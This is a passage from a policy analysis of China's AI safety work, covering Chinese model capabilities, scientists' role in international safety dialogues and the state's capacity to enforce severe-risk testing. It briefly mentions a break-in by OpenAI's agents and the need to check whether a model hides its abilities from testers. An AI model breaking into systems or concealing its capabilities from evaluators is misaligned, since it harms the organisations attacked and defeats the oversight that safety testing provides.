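Chinese models are now capable enough for such failures to matter. RANE describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. This skill also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

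Elmgren, Singer and Guest judged in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that Chinese work on risk evaluation was improving but less mature than British and American work. That judgement is more than a year old and the field moves quickly, but Wang Zhiwei's complaint about missing tests suggests it was still at least partly right in September 2026.

### Exchanges between scientists

Chinese scientists have worked with foreign colleagues on severe AI risks for longer than their government has. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings about rogue or misused AI. Xue Lan signed two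 of the three statements the dialogues had produced by mid-2025.

They also give these warnings inside China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said of AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A scientist of his standing could hardly have said this at China's main AI event if the subject were politically forbidden.

Chinese experts also helped with the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit to establish what scientists know about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, led the work. According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped to oversee the report published in January 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was on its expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Ng was one of the writers. The report presents evidence to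 governments without imposing duties on them, which made it an easy project for China to support.

Foreign researchers also take part in Chinese-led safety work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, as did Alibaba Cloud and several Chinese state institutes. In July 2026 Bengio and Xue spoke at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai, where topics included AI that improves itself. The preface to Framework 3.0 raised the same danger two months later. The forum may have influenced the preface, but the concern could also have come from news coverage that summer.

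The scientists' influence on policy is uncertain. Singer and colleagues think that a speech by Xi may show the influence of the Association's experts, but that the government's backing for the Association probably has more to do with wanting to take part in global discussions. Other advisers are less alarmed. The think tank that tested the coding models acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese officials had raised AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it.

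### Enforcement at home and the claim of weak capacity

China's record on domestic AI rules casts doubt on some accounts of its absence from safety texts, which suggest that its institutions are too weak or scattered to carry out a serious commitment. The government requires companies to register public services, assess them before launch and label synthetic content. Since it can keep an unregistered chatbot off the market, it could also make a company run a cyberattack test, perhaps by adding the result to the documents that registration already requires.

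According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, many Chinese experts believe that China has a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework, and they ask why Americans should lead the discussion. They have a point about legal powers, since the United States has no federal duty to report incidents.

But success with content rules doesn't fully carry over to severe risks. An official can type a forbidden question into a chatbot and read the answer. A regulator needs specialists, a secure laboratory and perhaps several weeks with a model to find out whether it can break into a power company's network or is hiding its abilities from the tester. Registration also does little to control models that are never released to the Chinese public.

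China therefore appears to have the power to make its companies test for severe risks, but it lacks some of the technical means to check their results. The leadership could reduce that gap fairly quickly with more money and staff if it wanted to. Chinese agencies' domestic record does not show whether they would report bad news abroad, because none of the rules they have enforced so far required them to tell a foreign government anything.
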